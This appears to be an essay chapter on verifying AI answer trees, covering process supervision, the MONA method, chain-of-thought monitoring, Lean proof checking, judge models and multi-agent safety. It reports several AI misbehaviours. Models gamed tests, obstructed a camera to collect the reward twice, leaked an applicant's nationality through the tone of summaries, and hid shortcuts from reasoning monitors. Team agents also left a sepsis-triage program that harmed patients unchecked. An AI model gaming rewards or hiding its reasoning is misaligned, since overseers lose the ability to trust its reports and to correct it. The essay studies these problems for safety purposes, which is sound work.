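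Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than grading each step, as long as the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. This holds even though one grade for a long chain doesn't show which step deserved it, and ten options at each of five steps give 100,000 possible chains. The February 2025 version adds the qualification "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. The extra data needed may therefore grow like a fixed power of the number of steps, but not exponentially. That can still be a lot, since the square of 100 steps is 10,000. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the training algorithms are probably to blame.

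The theorem is about how well a system can learn to earn its reward. It doesn't guarantee that the steps will mean what they appear to mean, and cost estimates of 65 and 15 million would satisfy it just as well as estimates of 60 and 20 million.

Jia and colleagues also show how to derive an ideal grade for each step from final results alone. The grade is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

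V(s) is the expected final result from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected final result after taking step a in that situation. A step gets a good grade, or positive advantage, if Q(s, a) is higher than V(s). Grading every step resembles process supervision, but these grades measure only how much a step helps the final score. In the loan task, a summary whose tone reveals the nationality would have a positive advantage because it improves the expected decision.

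Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, grade steps against facts instead. Their main test is chess. A model first learns to write its analysis in a fixed format, which considers several moves and states for each one whether it captures a piece, how the game would probably continue, and the chance of winning. The model then names the best move. Because the format is fixed, a program can extract each claim and compare it with the rules or with the output of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The total reward is

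R = R_form + R_acc + λ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)

R_form rewards the correct format, and R_acc rewards a good move. Each r grades one kind of claim, each w is its weight, and λ sets how much the claims count compared with the move. During training, the weights shift towards the claims that the model still gets wrong most often. The table compares this method with a model that only learned the format and with one that learned the format and then trained on final moves alone.

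| Model and training | Best move found | Average error of stated winning chances | Move agrees with the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, final move only | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, final move only | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
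| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Training on the final move alone made both models much better at chess but made their analysis worse. In more than two thirds of positions, the trained Llama model played a move other than the one it had rated highest. In a tree, this would be like a recomposing node ignoring its subanswers. The Qwen model also analysed fewer different moves, 1.65 on average instead of 2.20, and often repeated the same one. When the reward included the claims, both models played just as well and their analysis became better than before.

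Training a small Qwen model on final answers raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of its answers that matched its own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. When trained with graded steps, the model reached 76.3% accuracy, and its answers matched its reasoning 88.9% of the time. Grading the steps therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least where a program can check them.

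Even so, accurate winning chances don't show that a model used them to choose its move.

Most nodes in a tree about tram lines make claims that no program can check the way Stockfish checks chess moves, such as that an offer is vague about costs. Developers can train another model to grade such steps, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these learned graders can be biased or badly calibrated, and that a model can learn to exploit their mistakes. A reward for the final answer doesn't grade the individual steps, but it is harder to exploit if the answer can be checked reliably.

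### Approval before the results are in

Farquhar and colleagues set out to stop rewards for later steps from distorting earlier ones. They call their method MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model in situation s learns to take the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

With MONA, it maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

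Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person or another model, and may take as long as necessary, but must not look at what the action led to. The model can still learn to plan ahead if the overseer can see in advance why the plan is good.

MONA targets reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, though it does have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

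In the loan task, MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training but did not pass the reward for the decision back to the first step. The model got roughly the best score achievable without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests, regardless of how well they covered the problem, and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for example by giving them all the same expected output. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which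 may have affected how it learned.

The third experiment used a small simulated world where an agent pushes a block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a block going in, so an agent that plans far enough ahead learns to obstruct the camera with one block and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent did not learn to do this. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do well, but even with large errors they could find a planning distance at which it solved the task without cheating.

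The overseer's ignorance of the results was essential. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model make the decision from the summary, and used the result as approval for the summary. This is close to the step grades that Jia and colleagues derive from final results. The summaries again revealed nationality through their tone, and the frozen model responded to it. Its parameters were fixed, so it couldn't have learned a code during training. It presumably judged applicants more harshly when the summary sounded gloomy. Training one node on the result of the whole tree can therefore be enough to exploit the model intuition in the other nodes, even if nobody trains them.

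MONA doesn't prevent a model from cheating within one step, such as by writing a program that contains the expected test results. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately, which is another reason to limit node size. Their two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about a tree with hundreds of nodes.

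This training also makes a node less capable. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance. Similarly, a node might predict from the wording of an offer that the price will rise by a fifth. If the overseer can't tell whether a fifth is right, the node learns to give whatever figure seems plausible to the overseer, and loses some of the intuition that made it useful. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they see today's risks as limited. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer judge.

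### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

An overseer who wants to know how a node reached its answer will be tempted to grade its chain of thought as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) describes a case where this happened by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. The model came from a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

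During training, wording that openly discussed shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

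A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone tracking the wording would have seen a 61% drop and concluded that the problem was going away.

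According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview accidentally exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Redwood suspects this is because the models don't separate their reasoning clearly from their output, so training on the output also changes how they reason in writing. It doesn't think the accidents are the main reason.

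The effect probably depends on how strong the training pressure is. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that penalising bad intentions in the chain of thought could at first make agents better behaved and more capable, but too much training taught them to hide their intentions while still cheating. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies also disagree on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor.

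Suppose graders mark down a leaf whenever its reasoning mentions what the user would like to hear. The model can earn a better grade by ignoring the user's wishes or by no longer mentioning them. Omitting them is especially easy in small nodes, because a leaf can often answer its short question without a chain of thought, so leaving something out doesn't make the answer worse.

Grading only what a node returns, as a precaution to keep its chain of thought ungraded, still means grading part of the tree's reasoning, because each node's output is a step in that reasoning. If graders reward notes for sounding careful, the model will learn to write notes that sound careful. It has less to gain from wording if graders check the claims themselves, such as whether Annex C really omits the pipes. Even an ungraded chain of thought may gradually become less informative if Redwood is right that pressure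 on the output spreads.

Developers can at least test whether the reward accidentally depends on the chain of thought. Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought in random training samples and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that a process for catching most such errors before training would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks to set up.

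## Checking a node's answer, and what is left to trust

Even if developers train every node with care, the user still has to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Suppose a leaf estimates that moving the water pipes for a tram line will cost 20 million. The user can check this by splitting the question into how many metres of pipe have to move and what it costs to move each metre. If the model answers 10,000 metres and 2,000 per metre, the product is 20 million, so the estimate looks better supported, but it now rests on two numbers that nobody has checked.

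Splitting the leaf questions only adds more leaves. With two subquestions per split, ten rounds turn one leaf into 1,024, and each of the 1,023 nodes above them has to split a question and combine the answers, which also takes judgement. Having another node check an answer doesn't help either, because the check is just another answer from the model. Since every finite tree has leaves, some answers will always have no subanswers to support them. A tree would then only change which answers have to be trusted, however good the model is and however carefully people split the questions.

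Although this shows that a tree can't finish checking itself, the leaves may still be easier to check than the question at the top. Nobody can look up today what moving the pipes will cost, but the water company probably has maps that show how many metres of pipe lie under the route. Splitting makes progress when it leads to questions that something other than the model can settle.

### Proofs that a computer checks

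In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can check a node's answer. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a step of a proof only if fixed rules of logic allow it. Once the kernel accepts a step, nobody needs to split it further or trust the intuition the model used to propose it.

The classification of finite simple groups shows this on a large scale. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and the theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

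The human proof was something like a decomposition tree, with articles as its nodes. The agents found many errors in these articles. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a problem in a published argument for the theorem, which their own proof avoids by taking another route. The classification itself held up, but expert readers had missed errors that came to light when the proof was checked by computer, without relying on anyone's reputation.

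However, the kernel can't check whether a statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

In this case people would notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than people wanted is more dangerous, because its proof will succeed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who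 reads only that a result "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, about one for every 7,700 lines of proof. Even so, the mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement is correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is reasonable, because a careless error in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. But it means that people trust the statement partly because of the proof, when their trust in the proof was supposed to depend on checking the statement.

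The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 was in a better position. Its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives this as one of four grounds for certifying the proof. The other three are that dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and got the same exported file, that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the file is exactly the one in Mathlib, and that several checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also recorded that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with an AI agent, but this matters little because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them.

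Checking a formal proof also doesn't show that the explanation accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean can succeed by changing the argument. Lean then confirms the theorem, but the written proof remains unchecked. They find such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. So someone who reads the written proof to learn why the result holds may be reading a different argument from the one Lean checked, much as a model's account of how it added two numbers can differ from how it did.

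### Who checks the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it's even, and otherwise tripling it and adding 1, always leads to 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker.

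*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains how a false proof got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The kernel skipped a check on one part of an expression. nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made it accept what the false proof put there. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after someone reported the kernel bug, and a newer version of nanoda had already fixed the other bug.

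Lawrence Paulson, who created another proof assistant, took a pessimistic view in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. De Moura replies in effect that a second checker does help if people keep it up to date, because the false proof needed two different bugs. He seems right about accidental errors, since two separately written programs will rarely go wrong on the same proof by chance. Independence protects less against a capable model that searches for a proof both programs will wrongly accept. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to, though AI had become very good at finding them.

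Breitner responded by supervising Claude as it wrote a checker, con-leche, and proved that the checker can't accept a proof of a false statement. Something has to check that proof too, which brings the regress back. The official kernel checked it, as de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), and the proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors. To guard against them, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into a second programming language and to prove that the translation follows the same method.

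Readers still have to trust a few programs and axioms, but the number of these doesn't grow with the work, as the number of unchecked answers in a tree does. Someone who accepts the checkers and axioms can accept the next 43 million lines on the same basis, and only has to read the new statement.

Few leaves in ordinary trees contain a claim that a computer could check this way. For example, nobody has defined in Lean what it means for a construction company to be reliable. Developers can still use ordinary programs for the parts that have exact rules, such as adding up prices or checking that a quotation appears in an offer.

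### Answers that people already know

If nobody can prove an answer, developers can at least test how often the node is right. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought did this with trees that answered questions about research papers. The developers started with a small tree and ran it on papers for which they had the correct answers. When a final answer was wrong, they traced it to the node that had failed, split that node or changed its prompt, and tried again. The table shows the accuracy on papers they had held back.

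| Task | Answers tested | First tree | Refined tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language technology | 100 | 38% | 69% |

In the first tree, one model picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and another answered from that paragraph. For 14 of the trials, the tree wrongly reported that there was no placebo, and every time the first model had missed the paragraph that mentioned the placebo most clearly. A person looking only at the final answers might have concluded that the second model couldn't recognise a placebo. On the question about treatment, 80% of the errors also came from the first model. When people supplied the right paragraphs, accuracy rose from 53% to 77% with no other change.

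Much of the improvement came from changes other than finer splitting. On the question about treatment, better paragraph selection raised accuracy to 61%, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised it to 70%. The questions about language technology mostly tested whether the same tree would work in another field, and it did. The models used are long out of date, but people can still use the procedure with newer ones.

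Measuring the error rate depends on having correct answers. Reppert and colleagues write that "we always have access to the correct answer", but for the medical questions they had to produce those answers themselves. Two hired workers each wrote one, and a trusted member of Ought's staff turned them into a final version, often with substantial changes. The developers corrected mistakes they later noticed in these answers. The error rate they measured therefore compares the tree's answers with those of careful people, who are sometimes wrong too.

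A measured rate also needs many tests before it means much for a large tree. Getting 13 of 20 placebo descriptions right is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 43% to 82%. If a leaf makes no mistakes in n tests, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, so 300 faultless answers put it below 1%. That isn't enough for a tree with 100 leaves in which one mistake spoils the result. For such a tree to succeed 95% of the time, each leaf's error rate has to be about 0.05%, and showing that takes almost 6,000 faultless answers. (This assumes that the leaves fail independently.)

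Many questions have no answers to test against. Reppert and colleagues note that people can then judge the process only by its own logic and consistency. If a direct answer disagrees with the answer from a split, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. A city could instead test the tree on similar questions, such as what finished tram lines cost. The measured rate then applies only as far as the new line resembles the old ones. The model's training data may also include the finished lines' costs. If the model recalls those costs instead of estimating them, it will do better on the test than on the unbuilt line.

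### Passing the check to a judge

When there are too many answers for people to check, developers often have another model check them. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) did this in *PaperBench*, using a tree of grading criteria. The task was to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. They therefore worked with the papers' authors to split "the paper's main contributions have been reproduced" into more specific criteria, stopping when an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes, about as long as the worker in Ought's thought experiment had. This took several weeks per paper and produced 8,316 leaves in total.

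The judge, a model, passes or fails each leaf separately, which gives a score s of 1 or 0. People have given each node a weight w for its importance. The score of the node above is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

and so on up to the top. A program does this calculation, so the judge can't ignore the leaves when it comes to the final score. What remains is the judgement at each leaf, and the judgement of the people who chose the criteria and their weights.

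Some leaves ask only whether the code appears to do the right thing. Others ask whether a certain experiment ran, or whether its results match the paper. Starace and colleagues included these other leaves because people can't fully determine whether code is correct by reading it. If they could, the first kind would in principle be enough, since correct code gives correct results. They reran every attempt on a fresh computer, so the judge could look at output that the model being tested couldn't simply have typed in. Like a proof checker, an experiment gives the judge evidence besides what seems plausible.

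The researchers compared the judge's grades with those of human experts to find out how far to trust it. On a measure where a perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.49, their judge scored 0.83. Running the judge cost about $66 per attempt. Accepting a grade still means trusting the judge instead of the model that did the work, and trusting the experts used to check the judge, but the comparison measures how often the judge and the experts disagree.

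Errors at the leaves don't simply average out. Suppose an attempt really meets 20% of the criteria, all equally important, and the judge gets 16% of the leaves wrong, whether they deserve a pass or a fail. It passes 84% of the good leaves and 16% of the bad ones, so the score is

0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.16 ≈ 0.30

The attempt scores 30% instead of 20% because it has more bad leaves that can pass by mistake than good leaves that can fail by mistake. Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this, but only if those rates stay the same. They may change if a newer model writes more convincing code, or if training rewards a model for whatever the judge passes. A judge with the same training as the model it grades may also make the same mistakes.

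### Teams that don't check the whole

A tree can have a reliable check at every leaf and still give a harmful answer, because nobody checks the result as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each part to a separate agent running on the same model.

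In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases but keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. Nobody could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least

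(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to favour, and the measure of safety was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 the gap was about 35 points, and with two less capable models it was 5 points or less. Capability alone doesn't explain this, because on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

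Another model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, found that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. They tended to stay within their own part, which is often desirable, but here it left no agent looking after the result. Srinivasan and colleagues then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team remained after accounting for these three behaviours. The figures are differences in the share of cases caught, across all models.

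| Arrangement | Advantage over the basic team | Advantage left after accounting for testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.039 |
| Team with a group chat | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| Team with a safety lead | 0.264 | 0.064 |
| Team with a safety document | 0.152 | 0.144 |
| Team with both lead and document | 0.318 | 0.120 |

For the single agent, the behaviours account for (0.241 − 0.039)/0.241, or 84%, of the advantage. This explanation is only statistical, so some other kind of carefulness may be causing both the extra testing and the better programs. The connection was much weaker on the news task.

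Reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. It worked best to give one agent responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any part, along with a document that set out what safety required. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious within their own parts.

Every agent in these teams could open the shared files and run the complete program, but many didn't. Under context isolation, a leaf couldn't. A tree that isolates its leaves therefore needs a node near the top to test the combined result, and that node must be large because it has to take in everything. It will also rely heavily on model intuition, which makes it among the hardest parts of the tree to inspect, even though it is the best placed to catch a dangerous result.

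The study has this problem too. A Claude model judged whether other Claude models had behaved responsibly. It had to support each finding with an exact quotation, which a reader can look up. In another set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, and a Claude model graded the ethics of each proposal on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers collected five grades per proposal, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct for a consistent preference in the judge.

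### A tree that knows what its nodes know

All these checks examine individual answers or the final result. Christiano proposed a condition, ascription universality, that would make checking each leaf less important. It roughly means that the tree as a whole should know anything that a computation inside it knows. If a leaf's model has learned that a certain phrase in an offer tends to precede a price increase, someone who asks the tree about the offer should find this out too. If the condition held, a node could not use knowledge against the user that the tree as a whole lacked.

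To compare what the tree and the computation know, we first have to say what each believes. We treat the tree's answers to questions as its beliefs. This doesn't work for every computation, so Christiano allowed any reasonable way of interpreting a computation as having beliefs. For example, a chess program might be interpreted as having beliefs about the rules of chess, or about how people play. The tree has to do at least as well as the computation under every such interpretation.

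"At least as well" can't mean that the tree is always closer to the truth, because even a bad guess is sometimes lucky. Christiano defined it from the point of view of a particular person. Let E be that person's expectation, E_T[X] the tree's estimate of some quantity X, and Φ any simple fact about the estimates of the tree and of the computation. The tree is better informed if, for every X and Φ,

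E[X | Φ] = E[E_T[X] | Φ]

The tree meets the condition if someone who learned both estimates would go with the tree's. Suppose the tree's estimate is that the tram line will cost 5% more than the offer states, while activity inside the model at one leaf indicates an estimate of 20% more. If a sensible person who learned both figures would move towards 20%, the leaf contains information that the tree's estimate leaves out, and the tree fails the condition.

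No single tree could meet this for every computation, since there are always more sophisticated computations. Christiano therefore asked for a method that builds a suitable tree for each computation, only slightly more powerful than the computation. The difficult case is a program that tries out a huge number of rules, keeps one that has predicted well, and applies it to something new. The rule's record gives people good reason to believe the prediction, but they may have no idea why the rule works. This describes model intuition fairly well. The tree can't ignore such a rule, because then it would lack information that the leaf has. It has to work out what the rule implies about the world. Christiano hoped that interpreting the rule wouldn't be much harder than finding it, but he gave only informal arguments for this, and he worried most about computations that "just work".

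One reader thought it impossible in general to infer what an agent believes from what it does. Christiano replied that he didn't need one correct reading, because the tree has to match all the reasonable ones, but he had no precise account of "reasonable". Another reader pointed out that the equation fails if the person judging knows something the tree can't, such as a random number they have just thought of. Christiano agreed that the tree would have to know every fact the person knows, and expected someone to find a better definition.

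A tree with small nodes, whose workers see only short inputs, also loses knowledge such as the translator's feel for French, so it can't be better informed than a model that keeps that knowledge. Christiano considered judging the tree from the point of view of someone who also lacks the knowledge. He gave the example of an AI that looks safe to anyone who doesn't know much chemistry. It might still cause a chemical accident, but he thought people should be fairly happy with that result. A reader saw no reason to trust a less informed point of view over one's own, and Christiano conceded that needing a less informed point of view was probably a flaw in the definition.

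Present trees don't come close to meeting the condition. When a leaf returns "1996", the nodes above it receive only a year. The model may have some internal sign that it was guessing, but the leaf's output doesn't include it unless someone asks, and the answer then comes from the same model.

### Marking every use of Magic

Conjecture, an AI safety company, used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most of modern machine learning and a lot of human intuition. Under its Cognitive Emulation proposal, developers would build AI systems out of parts that reason the way people do. They would use as little Magic as possible and record each place where they used it and why.

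Conjecture compared this with Rust, a programming language that normally prevents certain memory errors. Where Rust can't guarantee that code is safe, the programmer has to mark it "unsafe". If the program later corrupts its memory, people know where to look first. In a tree, one could similarly mark the nodes where a model answers, but not those where an ordinary program does the work. The marks would show at a glance how much of an answer depends on model intuition.

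The comparison works only if the unmarked parts are safe whatever the marked parts do. In Rust, a mistake in an unsafe section can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses, so programmers keep these sections small and control what passes in and out. Conjecture likewise wants parts that don't "leak", meaning nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Language makes this difficult. In the loan application experiment, a summary that followed all its instructions still conveyed the applicant's nationality through its tone. A label on the node that wrote the summary would have been accurate, but nobody could have learned about the tone from it.

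In most trees, the marks would also be nearly everywhere, because a model does almost all the work. A leaf that copies a date from a document would get the same mark as one that predicts a company's behaviour. Removing the mark from the prediction would mean replacing it with steps that people understand, and nobody knows how to do that without losing much of what the model can do. Conjecture accepted that its approach would be slower and pointed to chess, where Deep Blue required a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by itself.

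Critics mostly doubted that resembling humans would make a system safe. Conjecture argued that people have long experience of building beneficial systems out of human workers. One commenter disagreed, citing the corporations racing each other to build powerful AI. The same commenter noted that making a system safe for the reasons humans are safe requires knowing those reasons. Another critic thought that outsiders would have to take the system's safety on faith, as they do with ordinary models. Conjecture had decided not to publish most of the technical details, which made this objection harder to answer.

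### One tree, leaf by leaf

Marks help show what an answer is based on, even if they can't remove the intuition. Reppert and colleagues show a simplified version of one of their trees, with every intermediate answer, for the question of whether a medical trial used a placebo. In this trial, communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania received either the antibiotic azithromycin or an inactive liquid in an identical bottle.

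One branch identifies the groups the trial compared, describes each, and checks whether any looks like a placebo group and whether participants could tell which group they were in. The other checks whether each paragraph in the paper indicates a placebo. Fixed rules combine the answers, and a separate part of the tree describes the placebo.

| Part of the tree | Its answer | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
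| Rules that combine the answers | A placebo was used | Proved, in the sense that anyone can check each application |
| Does this paragraph indicate a placebo? | "Yes" for some, "Unclear" for others | Measured indirectly, since the tree classified 98% of 48 trials correctly |
| What was the placebo? | The same liquid without the antibiotic, in an identical bottle | Measured, with 65% of 20 descriptions correct |
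| Which of two paragraphs is more relevant? | Paragraph 12 rather than paragraph 7 | Merely trusted |
| Which groups did the trial compare? | Azithromycin and placebo | Merely trusted |
| Could participants tell which group they were in? | "Yes" | Merely trusted, and apparently wrong |

No leaf is proved. We can be certain only about whether the tree followed its rules. Under one rule, for example, the tree concludes that there was no placebo if even one paragraph indicates this. A computer can confirm that the tree applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule is a sensible way to read a medical paper.

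This rule makes the 98% fairly good evidence about the paragraph leaves. Suppose a paper has 50 paragraphs and each leaf wrongly answers "No" 1% of the time. For trials that did use a placebo, the chance that all 50 leaves avoid this mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. About eight of the 20 such trials in the test should then have come out wrong. The tree made only one mistake in all 48 trials, so the true rate of this error must be well below 1%.

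The leaf about whether participants could tell their groups apart gets no such support. Its answer was "Yes", although the bottles were identical and the tree's own description of the placebo included this fact. Reppert and colleagues found that whenever this branch indicated a possible placebo, it also indicated that participants might be able to tell the groups apart. The rules then converted the branch's verdict to "Unclear", and the paragraphs determined the final answer, which was right. Someone checking whether a trial had kept participants from guessing their treatment might reuse this leaf because its tree was right 98% of the time, but the leaf would probably give them the wrong answer.
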